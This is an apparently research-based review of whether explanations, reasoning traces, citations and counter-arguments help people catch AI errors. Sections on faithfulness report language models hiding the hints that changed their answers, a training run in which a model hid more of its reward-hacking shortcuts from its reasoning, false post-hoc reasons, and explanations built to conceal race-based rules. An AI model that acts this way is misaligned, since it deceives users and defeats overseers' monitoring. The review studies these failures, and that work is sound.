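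Failures on simple diagrams did not reduce bids significantly more than failures on complex ones. They did have a slightly larger effect on how useful people said they expected AI to be, so people's ratings and behaviour differed here too.

### Telling people where the AI fails

Developers can also tell users directly what testing has shown about an AI's weak spots. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested "behaviour descriptions", which state how well an AI does on a particular group of cases, such as one kind of bird. The 225 participants worked on tasks involving fake reviews, satellite images and birds. The descriptions could raise accuracy by helping people spot the AI's failures and by making them rely on it more where it was more accurate.

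Hussein Mozannar and colleagues (2023) added training based on groups of similar cases in which people rely on the AI too much or too little. A program finds the groups, and a language model describes each one in words. People then practise on examples from each group and get feedback. The training raised accuracy by about 5% when people looked for traffic lights in blurry images, but it was less effective when they answered questions with help from ChatGPT.

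Both methods show people how often the AI is right on similar cases, which an explanation of a single answer usually leaves out. Chen and colleagues' examples worked in much the same way when they included the AI's past errors. But developers can describe only the failures they have found, and they have to repeat the work when an update changes those failures.

### Explanations that people can question

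A single explanation may not tell users what they want to know, so some researchers let them ask questions. In TalkToModel, built by Dylan Slack and colleagues (2023), a language model turns a question into a command that a program can run. For example, it turns "What if she earned 500 dollars more?" into an instruction to change the income, rerun the AI and report the new prediction. Most people who tried TalkToModel preferred it to a dashboard, and participants answered questions about the AI more accurately with it. The study did not test whether they would reject the AI's wrong predictions.

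He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, tested the effect on decisions. Their system matched five questions about a loan application to five methods:

| Question | Method |
|---|---|
| How does a detail such as income affect predictions in general? | A chart of how predictions change as that detail varies |
| Which details mattered most here? | SHAP |
| What is the smallest change that would flip the prediction? | Counterfactual explanation |
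| What if the applicant's details were different? | Rerunning the AI with the new details |
| Which steps led to this prediction? | The path through a decision tree |

The 306 participants judged ten applications, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right on seven. One group saw no explanations. A second found the five methods on a dashboard, and a third reached them through a chatbot with fixed buttons. A fourth used a version of that chatbot that also asked them to compare their own reasons with the AI's. The fifth typed questions to a chatbot that ran on GPT-4. Each application had only two possible answers, so the published averages also imply how much right and wrong advice people accepted:

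| | Accuracy | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 62% | 76% | 70% | 22 min |
| Dashboard | 65% | 86% | 85% | 34 min |
| Chatbot with buttons | 67% | 90% | 87% | 52 min |
| Chatbot comparing reasons | 64% | 85% | 85% | 45 min |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 63% | 87% | 93% | 62 min |

All four ways of exploring explanations made people accept more advice, and none made them better at telling right advice from wrong. The differences in accuracy were not significant. When people's first answer was right and the AI's advice was wrong, they kept their answer 57% of the time without explanations, 29% with the dashboard and 11% with the GPT-4 chatbot. Each person saw only three wrong recommendations, and the researchers added the GPT-4 group later as a follow-up, so the size of the drop to 11% is uncertain.

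Tests by He and colleagues found no significant gain in understanding with a chatbot over the dashboard, although they summarise their results as showing one. People who used the GPT-4 chatbot were significantly worse than those with the other displays at naming the details that most affected the AI's advice. Across the experiment, people who felt they understood the AI better also tended to accept more wrong advice. The feeling may not have caused the mistakes, because people more inclined to trust automated systems in general also rated their understanding higher.

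## Do a language model's reasons and citations help readers spot its errors?

The chatbots that He and colleagues tested passed on explanations calculated by other methods, such as SHAP. Most people who use a language model instead see reasons that the model wrote itself, which it can write as easily for a wrong answer as for a right one. For *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) took wrong answers to 12 factual questions and asked ChatGPT why each was correct. It wrote a fluent paragraph every time. Readers rated how well the reasons justified the answer at 5.52 out of 7 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong.

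Many current models also write a reasoning trace before their final answer. Chat products often show a short summary instead, which is quicker to read but may leave out the step that went wrong. Even a full trace may not accurately describe how the model reached its answer.

### Reasons, sources or both

Kim and colleagues gave 308 people eight questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. On each question, fewer than half of the people in a pilot test had answered correctly. An invented AI called Theta was right on four of the eight. Its answer came alone or with a rationale, three clickable sources, or both. The sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate even when Theta's answer was wrong, so a reader who opened them had a good chance of finding the mistake.

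| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct decisions | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | −0.33 |
| With rationale | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | −0.17 |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 0.15 |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 0.10 |

The last two columns are calculated from the published acceptance rates. A negative d′ means people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. This happened because the researchers picked questions whose true answers sound unlikely.

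Rationales made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Sources made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, so the effect can't be explained by a general change in their willingness to accept answers. But adding a rationale to the sources undid most of the reduction in wrong answers accepted.

Whether people decide better with sources alone or with sources and a rationale depends on how often the AI is right. If people's acceptance rates stayed the same, sources alone would lead to more correct decisions up to an AI accuracy of about 57%, and sources with a rationale would lead to more above that. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, people would decide correctly 74% of the time with both and 69% with sources alone, but they would still catch fewer of the AI's errors with both.

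Rationales did much better on the law school questions in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, perhaps because readers could check them against the text of the question, which they can't do with a factual question such as how many people live in Brazil.

Rationales also made people less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. When Theta was wrong, people wanted to ask one 65% of the time if it gave only its answer, compared with 28% if it added a rationale. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of such experiments, suggests that an explanation can make an answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate, while a source reduces the effort of checking.

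### Why a contradiction is a useful warning

Three of the 12 rationales for wrong answers contradicted themselves, while none of the 12 for right answers did. In one of the three, Theta wrote that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half.

Readers who don't know the subject can still spot an error when a model contradicts itself, because at least one of two incompatible statements must be false. In the Brazil example, the model gave roughly correct figures while defending a false conclusion, so readers could find the mistake by simple division. Fluency doesn't help readers spot errors if the model is equally fluent when it is right and when it is wrong.

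Finding no contradiction is much weaker evidence. Of the 21 rationales without one, 12 were for right answers and nine were for wrong ones. A reader who started with even odds could raise their estimate of the chance that the answer was right to only 57%.

People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers when the rationale contradicted itself and 83.3% when it didn't. So contradictions helped people reject wrong answers, but people usually missed them or accepted the answer anyway. The comparison is imperfect because the contradictions arose by chance on three questions, and people may have doubted those answers for other reasons.

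### What readers miss in the steps

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, planted errors in step-by-step reasoning to see which ones readers notice. Each of 800 people saw a picture, a short description of a situation, and an AI's verdict on whether it was morally acceptable. The reasoning was either sound or had one of three flaws: a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail. Participants said whether it contained an error, then rated how much they agreed with the verdict and trusted the system:

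| Reasoning | Readers who reported an error | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

People who missed a planted error agreed with the verdict and trusted the system about as much as people who had read sound reasoning. On average, they rated their agreement at 4.08 and their trust at 3.12, compared with 3.30 and 1.99 among those who reported an error.

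People who agreed with a verdict were less likely to report a flaw in the reasoning behind it. They may have stopped looking for flaws once they agreed, or finding a flaw may have led them to disagree. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. People probably notice fewer errors in ordinary use than they did in the experiment, since the survey asked them directly whether there was an error.

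Missing steps are a particular problem because they are common. Park and colleagues found them in roughly 56% to 68% of the unaltered reasoning they examined from six models. Some of these omissions may be harmless, and readers may have thought some of the planted omissions too obvious to state. But a summary of a trace leaves out steps by design, so its readers have even less chance of noticing that an important one is missing.

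Confident phrases in the reasoning, such as "without doubt", made people less likely to report an error. They reported one in 40.5% of cases, compared with 47.0% when the wording was neutral. Their agreement and trust barely changed.

Kim and colleagues suggest using software to find contradictions and highlight them for readers. This looks feasible, since the six models that Park and colleagues tested caught 70% to 94% of the planted contradictions. The models caught only 30% to 68% of the missing steps.

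### Persuasive reasons and reasons written for checking

If confident wording discourages scrutiny, reasons written to persuade might discourage it even more. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* tested this on 320 people, who predicted someone's income or whether a student would pass a class. They saw GPT-4o's prediction alone or with a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation.

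Only the neutral rationales led to a statistically significant increase in how much people followed the AI, compared with the prediction alone. The researchers had expected more persuasive rationales to have a larger effect, but the extremely persuasive ones, which used exaggerated and manipulative language, had a smaller effect and slowed people's decisions. The researchers suspect that people didn't find them convincing. None of the rationales significantly improved accuracy.

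Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, took the opposite approach, designing traces for people to check. The model wrote each step so that a reader could verify it without rereading the rest. Readers could click on a step to see which earlier steps it depended on. They could also correct a step and have the model redo the steps after it. Eighty people used either these traces or ordinary step-by-step reasoning to judge four solutions to maths problems, two of which were wrong.

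| | Ordinary reasoning | Reasoning written for checking |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of use (1–7) | 5.69 | 6.09 |
| Usefulness (1–7) | 5.43 | 5.83 |
| Solutions judged correctly | 68% | 62% |
| People who caught at least one wrong solution | 24 of 43 | 13 of 37 |

People rated the new format as significantly easier and more useful, but it did not significantly change how accurately they judged the solutions. The groups were too small to rule out a modest benefit or harm. One possible reason for the result is that the new traces were about three times as long as the ordinary ones, because every step had to repeat its context. The extra reading may have offset any benefit from making each step easier to check.

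### How often people open a source

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source, and participants clicked on at least one in only 26% of the cases where they could. The rate was 64% in an earlier study by the same researchers, in which 16 people used ChatGPT and thought aloud during a video call. Those people may have been more careful because they were being watched and were asked to try different prompts.

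In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) found even less checking when 303 people asked a chatbot their own questions. Participants who received citations checked them for 9.8% of answers. The study counted a check when someone moved the mouse over a citation number to see a web address, which doesn't show that they read the page.

Kim and colleagues could compare people's answers when they opened a source with their answers when they didn't:

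| | Source opened | Source not opened |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 81.7% | 74.8% |
| Wrong answers rejected | 37.0% | 24.2% |
| Average time per question | 2.1 minutes | 1.1 minutes |

These rates give a d′ of about 0.57 when people opened a source and roughly zero when they didn't. People who opened a source spent about one extra minute per question and gave 11 more correct answers per 100. Some of that gain may come from the kind of person who opens sources, because the researchers couldn't assign people to read them.

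People accepted 63% of the wrong answers even after opening a source. Blanchard and colleagues distinguish between trying to verify an answer and succeeding. Someone can open a page and skim past the relevant figure, or read it without noticing that it conflicts with the AI's answer.

General warnings seem to do little to help people check AI answers successfully. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study of medical students in which the message "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how often they followed its diagnostic advice. In another study, interventions that drew attention to sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of specific false claims.

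### Links that do not support the answer

A bad link can reassure readers as much as a good one, since they seldom open links. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed answers from Google's AI Overviews, on topics such as inflation and gun control, to 4,927 US adults. Adding reference links raised people's trust in the answers and their willingness to share them. The increase was no smaller when the links were broken, invalid or made up.

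The links encouraged some checking, as people who saw them clicked more and spent longer on the answers than people who saw none. But they didn't trust answers with bad links any less. The experiment measured trust, not whether people could tell right answers from wrong ones, and a bad link removes a reason to believe an answer without proving it false.

Ding and colleagues showed some participants citations taken at random from answers to other people's questions, so the links worked but led to the wrong subject. Even random citations raised trust, though less than relevant ones did. One citation raised trust about as much as five. When people checked a random citation, the increase disappeared. They rated those answers 7.55 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations, a difference that could be due to chance. People could apparently tell from the web address alone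 that a source was irrelevant, but they would not be able to tell from it whether a page on the right subject contradicted the answer.

### When a citation makes checking cheaper

A citation saves effort if it leads quickly to a passage that confirms or refutes the claim. For the Brazil question, one of Theta's links led to a page about Brazil's population and another to a page about South America's. A reader had to find both figures and divide one by the other, which is much less work than searching from scratch but more than confirming a date in a highlighted sentence. A link to a long report may save almost no effort if the reader has to find the relevant paragraph.

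The source also needs to be independent of the answer. Ding and colleagues' relevant citations came from a web search for the text of the chatbot's answer. Such a search finds pages that resemble the answer, so if the answer repeats a common mistake, the pages may repeat it too.

Some citations look checkable but don't lead to a real source. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a US federal court sanctioned lawyers who had submitted court decisions that an AI had invented. An answer can also mention "research" or "experts" without identifying any source, so the reader has to find the evidence alone.

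Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, measured how often AI answers point to outside sources in 368,644 real exchanges where a user replied to a checkable claim or recommendation. A program detected wording that appealed to an outside authority in 31.9% of the AI's answers, but a written web address in only 1.33%. A manual check suggested that about a third of the program's detections of such wording were mistaken, which would lower the 31.9% to roughly 21%. The saved conversations may also lack links that users saw at the time.

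Users asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7% of these exchanges. They did each more often after answers with a web address, so links don't seem to stop people from questioning answers. This is only a correlation, and people may get more links on disputed subjects. The records also don't show whether users opened the links or whether their objections were right.

Asking the AI "Are you sure?" is an easy check, but the reply comes from the same system that may have made the mistake. In Kim and colleagues' think-aloud study, people repeated their tasks while asking ChatGPT for more explanation, sources or reasons it might be wrong. They gave the same final answer as before in 44 of 47 cases, and their confidence rose in 19 and fell in eight.

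Kim and colleagues suggest placing sources above the rationale or making them more prominent. When an answer was wrong, people opened sources 22% of the time if it came with a rationale and 28% of the time if it didn't, though the overall effect of rationales on clicking fell just short of statistical significance. The researchers have not tested whether either change would lead more people to read the sources.

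## What happens when an explanation is false?

An explanation can be false about the case or about how the AI reached its answer. Suppose an AI correctly identifies a bird as a cerulean warbler and says that it has a grey head. Cerulean warblers don't have grey heads, so a reader with a field guide can catch the mistake. Now suppose the AI points to the bird's white belly but actually recognised the species from the trees in the background. The bird does have a white belly, but the explanation isn't faithful, because the belly played no part in the answer. People who want others to trust an AI can also choose an explanation that hides what the AI does.

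### Wrong reasons for right answers

*The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues, 2023) tested factual mistakes like the grey head on 136 people, recruited mainly for their knowledge of birds. Each person identified 12 birds, first alone and then with an AI's answer and explanation. The AI identified six birds correctly and six incorrectly, and its explanation was wrong for three birds in each group.

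Some participants saw a sentence describing the bird, and others saw three photographs of similar birds. A wrong sentence misdescribed the species the AI had named, and a wrong set of photographs showed mostly other species. In one case the AI correctly named a Nashville warbler but showed a painted bunting, a yellow-breasted chat and an American redstart as similar birds.

*Imperfections of XAI* (Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) is a later analysis of what appears to be the same experiment. Wrong explanations made people more reluctant to accept the AI's advice, whether or not the advice was right. People were less likely to switch to the AI's right answers, but more likely to keep their own right answers when the AI was wrong. The drop in switching to right answers was larger among people who knew less about birds, according to the statistical analysis, although one sentence in the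 paper describes this result the other way round. Everyone saw an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether a wrong one is worse than none.

Rejecting an answer because of its bad explanation could not help on average here, because right and wrong answers came with bad explanations equally often. In practice, bad explanations may be more common with wrong answers. Suppose an AI identifies 90 of 100 birds correctly and gives a bad explanation for nine of its right answers and five of its wrong ones. A reader who rejects all 14 catches five errors but loses nine right answers. A bad explanation raises the chance of an error from 10% to 36%, which is a good reason to check the answer, but not to reject it without checking. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) warns that poor explanations can lead people to distrust useful advice in this way.

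Readers who don't notice that an explanation is wrong may also learn the mistake. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes another experiment by Spitzer's group, in which people classified architectural styles with the help of written explanations. Wrong explanations made people less accurate both while they had the AI's help and afterwards, when they worked on their own.

### How researchers test faithfulness

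Researchers can't easily read a language model's real reasons from its internal calculations, so most tests look for inconsistencies in its behavior. Researchers ask the model a question, then ask it again with a hint added, such as a note that a professor thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the change. The researchers then check whether the model's stated reasons mention the hint. If the reasons argue for B without mentioning the professor, they leave out the probable cause of the change.

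Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that language models can base an answer on a superficial cue but justify it with reasoning that conceals this, as *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) recounts. Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut the models' reasoning short or added mistakes to it. The models could still reach the right answer, so the answer did not always depend on the written steps.

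Models that write reasoning traces do better on the hint test, but they still often fail to mention a hint that changed their answer. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) reports results for seven kinds of hint. When a hint changed DeepSeek R1's answer, the model mentioned it 59% of the time for one kind, 6% to 34% of the time for five others, and never for the last. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tested without a reasoning trace, mentioned the hint at most 7% of the time. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude, reached a similar conclusion in a 2025 paper, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*.

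Mentioning a hint doesn't prove that the hint affected the answer. DeepSeek R1 mentioned six kinds of hint, and its answer had switched in 11% to 85% of the cases where it did so, depending on the kind.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions too, without artificial planted hints. For example, a model might answer "yes" both when asked whether river A is longer than river B and when asked whether B is longer than A, with a different argument each time. Each argument can look sensible on its own, so the problem appears only when someone compares the two. Models that write reasoning traces were generally more faithful, but not entirely.

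### Inserting a reason into the trace

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, planted a reason in the trace itself. They asked three models for lists on which one item almost always appeared, such as Einstein among the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They began the trace with an instruction to leave that item out, worded as if the model had written it. The instruction gave either a hostile reason (Einstein was human, and the model hated humans) or a mild one (pseudoscientists had misused his name). Afterwards, they asked the model why it had not mentioned Einstein.

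| | Item still listed, hostile reason | Item still listed, mild reason | Hostile reason admitted | Mild reason admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

Without the inserted sentence, all three models listed the item more than 99% of the time, so the trace influenced the answer. But when asked about the omission, the models usually gave unrelated reasons, such as preferring scientists who did most of their work in the 20th century.

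A user would have no reason to doubt this reply without reading the trace, which shows the inserted sentence. In this experiment, the trace was better evidence than an explanation requested afterwards. The admission rates may be somewhat too low, because the researchers used a strict definition and one passage suggests that they also questioned models that had kept the item on the list. This matters most for DeepSeek-R1, which often kept it.

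### A penalty that made shortcuts harder to see

Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's reasoning. A shortcut is a way of scoring well without doing the task as intended. Words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes these figures from the safety report Google published with the model.

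A rough calculation shows how this could mislead someone who reads only the reasoning. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts in a batch of tasks early in training and mentioned 89 of them. Later, in a similar batch, it took 26% more shortcuts, or 126, and mentioned about 80. The reader would see the number of mentioned shortcuts fall from 89 to about 80 and think the problem was shrinking, although the number of unmentioned shortcuts had risen from 11 to about 46.

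The run was small, and Google did not use it for any released model. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the rate at which the model mentioned shortcuts stayed about the same throughout. This suggests the penalty caused the change. Google gives the incident as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

Other kinds of training pressure may have a similar effect. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, researchers trained a model with a common penalty for straying from an earlier version's outputs. The model learned to take shortcuts while its reasoning described actually solving the problem.

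### Incomplete traces can still be useful

An incomplete reasoning trace can still help someone find a problem. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argued this in 2025 in *CoT may be highly informative despite "unfaithfulness"*. *CoT Monitoring*, by OpenAI researchers, also describes reading traces as a promising way to monitor models.

One argument for this view is that most planted hints are easy to use. A model can copy a professor's answer without writing anything about it, but it may be unable to do a long calculation or carry out a complicated plan without writing down the steps. Tests with simple hints could therefore make traces look less informative than they are for harder tasks. But *Lie to Me* (2026) describes research that separates faithfulness from "monitorability", meaning how well an observer can use the trace to follow what the model is doing. A model can seem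 faithful and still be hard to monitor if its trace leaves out an important factor.

An incomplete trace can still help readers judge whether a model took a shortcut, as Google's figures show. Suppose a model takes shortcuts on 10 of 100 tasks and never mentions one it didn't take. If it leaves out 11.2% of its shortcuts, as at the start of the training run, the chance that it took one falls from 10% to about 1% when the trace mentions none. If it leaves out 36.4%, the chance falls only to about 4%. Readers can't know which figure applies without separate tests of the model.

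### Explanations designed to mislead

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, studied explanations that hide something users would object to. They built a model that recommended whether judges should release defendants on bail. The model used race and gender and ignored earlier jail terms and missed court dates, although law students had said it should consider only the latter two. The researchers showed 41 of these students either the model's actual rules or one of three explanations, and asked whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

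| What the students saw | Would trust the model |
|---|---|
| The model's actual rules | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender, jail terms and missed court dates | 10% |
| Explanation with none of these | 70% |
| Explanation with jail terms and missed court dates only | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, but the differences between groups were large. According to their comments, the students mostly based their decision on whether race and gender appeared in the explanations. They read carefully enough to look for the right warning sign, so leaving it out easily misled them. A notice that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, did not prevent this.

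Comparing the explanations with the model's recommendations would not have helped much, because all three explanations matched at least 97% of the recommendations. They could match so closely because other details about a defendant, such as a postcode, can reveal race indirectly. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an explanation can even match every recommendation while naming the wrong detail. If two details always occur together, a rule based on either one gives the same results.

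The experiment measured trust in the model as a whole, not decisions about individual defendants. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) suggests that people can also be deceived about individual claims, and reports that such deception can strengthen belief in misinformation.

### Can readers notice?

A careful reader can notice when a trace supports one answer and the model gives another, and can spot a false fact if they know the subject well enough. But an explanation is faithful only if it matches what happened inside the model, which the reader can't see. A plausible explanation that leaves out the real cause can therefore look exactly like a faithful one. The tests above detect the difference by comparing several answers from the same model or by changing its reasoning.

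Users can try a simple version of these tests by asking a question in reverse, or by removing a detail they suspect and seeing whether the answer changes. In a small follow-up by Lakkaraju and Bastani, six law students could explore different explanations of the bail model, including how it treated defendants of different races. Only one trusted the model. Such tests work only if users suspect the right detail, and with a language model they may need to repeat the question several times, because its answers can vary by chance.

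How much a false explanation matters depends on what the user needs to know. In the experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, people could check the drawn maze routes directly, so it made no difference how the AI had found them. A court deciding whether to use a bail model needs to know whether the model treats defendants differently by race, and it can't learn that by checking single recommendations.

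## Does hearing the case against an answer help people judge it?

Readers who see only the reasons for an AI's answer have nothing to weigh them against. Seeing the case against it too lets them compare the two, which should help whenever the better argument tends to be on the right side. Bansal and colleagues tested a simple version of this by highlighting the words that supported each of two answers, and found no gain in accuracy. Later experiments went further by dropping the AI's recommendation or having language models argue for both sides.

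### Evidence without a recommendation

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Tim Miller imagines two friends who give advice. Bluster always tells you what to do and then defends it. Prudence asks what you are considering and offers evidence for and against it, but never gives an answer. When Miller described them to an audience of more than 100 people, only three preferred Bluster.

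Miller thinks most AI advice resembles Bluster's. He proposes "evaluative AI", which presents evidence for and against each option and recommends none. The idea draws on research into expert decision-makers, who use intuition to narrow the options and then look for evidence that supports or undermines each one. A recommendation can fix their attention on one option too early. Miller intends the approach for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where a person is accountable and has time to explore the options.

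Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the proposal on 302 people, who judged whether houses had a low, medium or high price. The AI measured how strongly each feature of a house counted for or against a price:

weight of evidence = log (share of houses at this price with the feature / share of other houses with it)

If 60% of high-priced houses have a fireplace and 30% of the others do, the ratio is 2 and its logarithm is positive, so a fireplace is evidence for a high price. If the ratio for a feature is below 1, its logarithm is negative and the feature is evidence against a high price.

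One group saw the AI's recommendation and the evidence about that price. A second group saw the same evidence without the recommendation, so they didn't know which price it was about. The third group saw the evidence for and against all three prices, with no recommendation. The AI was wrong for half of the 12 houses.

| Display | Agreed with the AI when it was right | Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | d′ |
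|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation with its evidence | 82.2% | 73.9% | 0.28 |
| The same evidence, recommendation hidden | 58.8% | 54.2% | 0.12 |
| Evidence on all three prices | 75.6% | 53.3% | 0.61 |

The d′ values are calculated from the published rates. People who saw evidence on all three prices agreed with the AI less often than those who saw a recommendation, but most of the difference was on houses where the AI was wrong. They took no longer to decide.

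Some of this difference may come from what people already knew about houses, because people who never see a recommendation have to rely more on their own judgment. Le and colleagues had no group without AI help, so they couldn't measure this. The evidence also came from the same model as the hidden recommendation and could mislead people in the same way. For one house, all the evidence about a medium price supported it, and every participant chose "medium" although the right answer was "high".

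A second test found no benefit. Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, asked 375 people to estimate the probability that each of four people in Germany earned more than the median income. The score was the average squared gap between the stated probability and the truth. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25.

| Help from the AI | Average score |
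|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 0.173 |
| Evidence for and against, always visible | 0.185 |
| None | 0.200 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 |
| Evidence for and against, shown on request | 0.230 |

The differences were not significant, and with only four estimates per person the scores were noisy. The last group came closest to Miller's proposal, since its members chose what evidence to look at. Only 57 of its 91 members opened the evidence in every round. Le and colleagues had shown the evidence automatically, which may partly explain their better result. A system that leaves people to seek out the opposing case can fail because they don't look for it.

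### Arguments for and against the AI's answer

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, kept the AI's answer on the screen and added arguments for and against it. They chose maths, physics and chemistry problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished secondary school, so they could follow an explanation but seldom solve the problem themselves. Each person judged eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment.

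The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five displays. One showed only R1's answer. The other four each added one of the following to the answer, namely R1's full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it. Another model wrote the arguments after R1 answered.

| Display | Right answers accepted | Correct judgments | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
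|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.9% | 53.8% | 53.3% | 0.19 |
| With summary of the trace | 64.6% | 56.2% | 52.2% | 0.32 |
| With argument for the answer | 75.0% | 58.3% | 58.4% | 0.46 |
| With arguments for and against | 67.7% | 60.4% | 46.9% | 0.54 |
| With full trace | 76.0% | 60.4% | 55.2% | 0.58 |

The last two columns are a calculation from the first two. (The paper's own figures for wrong answers accepted differ by about a point in places, which doesn't change the order of the d′ values.)

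In a study by Palod and colleagues, people accepted fewer answers when they saw arguments for and against an answer than when they read the full trace, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They accepted 57% of all answers with the two-sided arguments, the same as with the answer alone, compared with about 65% with the trace or the one-sided argument. The trace gave a slightly higher d′ (a measure of how well people tell right answers from wrong ones) than the two-sided arguments, and the one-sided argument gave a higher d′ than the answer alone. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that only the two-sided arguments improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

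Even the improvement over the answer alone is uncertain. Each group made about 200 judgments. If the displays were equally good, a gap as large as that between 53.8% and 60.4% would still appear by chance about one time in five.

The two best displays, the trace and the two-sided arguments, would also no longer perform equally well if the AI were more accurate. If it were right 90% of the time and people accepted answers at the same rates, they would judge 73% of answers correctly with the trace and 66% with the two-sided arguments. But they would catch more of the AI's errors with the two-sided arguments (53%) than with the trace (45%).

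People's opinions of the displays were a poor guide to their value. In 83% of cases, people said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, although another model had written it afterwards. They said this of the real trace in only 56.5% of cases. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly, compared with 36% and 67% when they didn't. Traces that made little sense to readers seem to have worked as a warning, since most of the answers that came with them were wrong.

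### The same trade-off in fact-checking

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) found a similar pattern with an older model, GPT-3.5. Eighty people each checked 20 claims, half of them false, which other people had written to be hard to verify. Some participants read the model's explanation of why it judged the claim true or false, a judgment that was right for 78% of the claims. Others read two explanations side by side, one arguing that the claim was true and one that it was false, and others read passages from Wikipedia.

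| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 61% | 49% | 0.25 |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% | 0.74 |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% | 0.76 |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% | 0.91 |
| Passages and one-sided explanation | 87% | 43% | 0.95 |

The d′ values are again calculated, and they count a person as accepting the AI's verdict whenever the two agree, even in the groups that never saw the verdict. Adding the opposing case to the explanation greatly reduced overreliance, but it also led people to reject many more of the AI's correct verdicts, and d′ barely changed. Because the AI was usually right, overall accuracy fell from 74% to roughly 69%. People who read the passages did at least as well as those who read two-sided explanations, but they took two and a half minutes per claim, compared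 with one minute for people who read a one-sided explanation. Each group had 16 people, so small differences in the table mean little.

Judging by their comments, participants compared how convincing the two arguments were in 42% of cases. In another 27%, they noticed that both explanations reached the same verdict, which happened when GPT-3.5 failed to argue for the side it was given. That failure was a useful clue, but it may become rarer as models improve, because a more capable model can make a plausible case for almost anything.

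When the explanations for and against an answer are both fluent, a reader may have no way to choose between them. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins. The explanation for it repeated that ranking, and the explanation against it gave his rank as fifth. A reader who doesn't know baseball needs a source to tell which is right, and neither explanation included one the reader could check immediately.

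### Debate between two AIs

Judging an AI's answers is harder when the AI knows more than anyone who could judge them. Research on how to supervise such systems is called scalable oversight. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two equally capable AIs debate a question in front of a human judge. Each AI tries to win, so it has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The proposal works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie.

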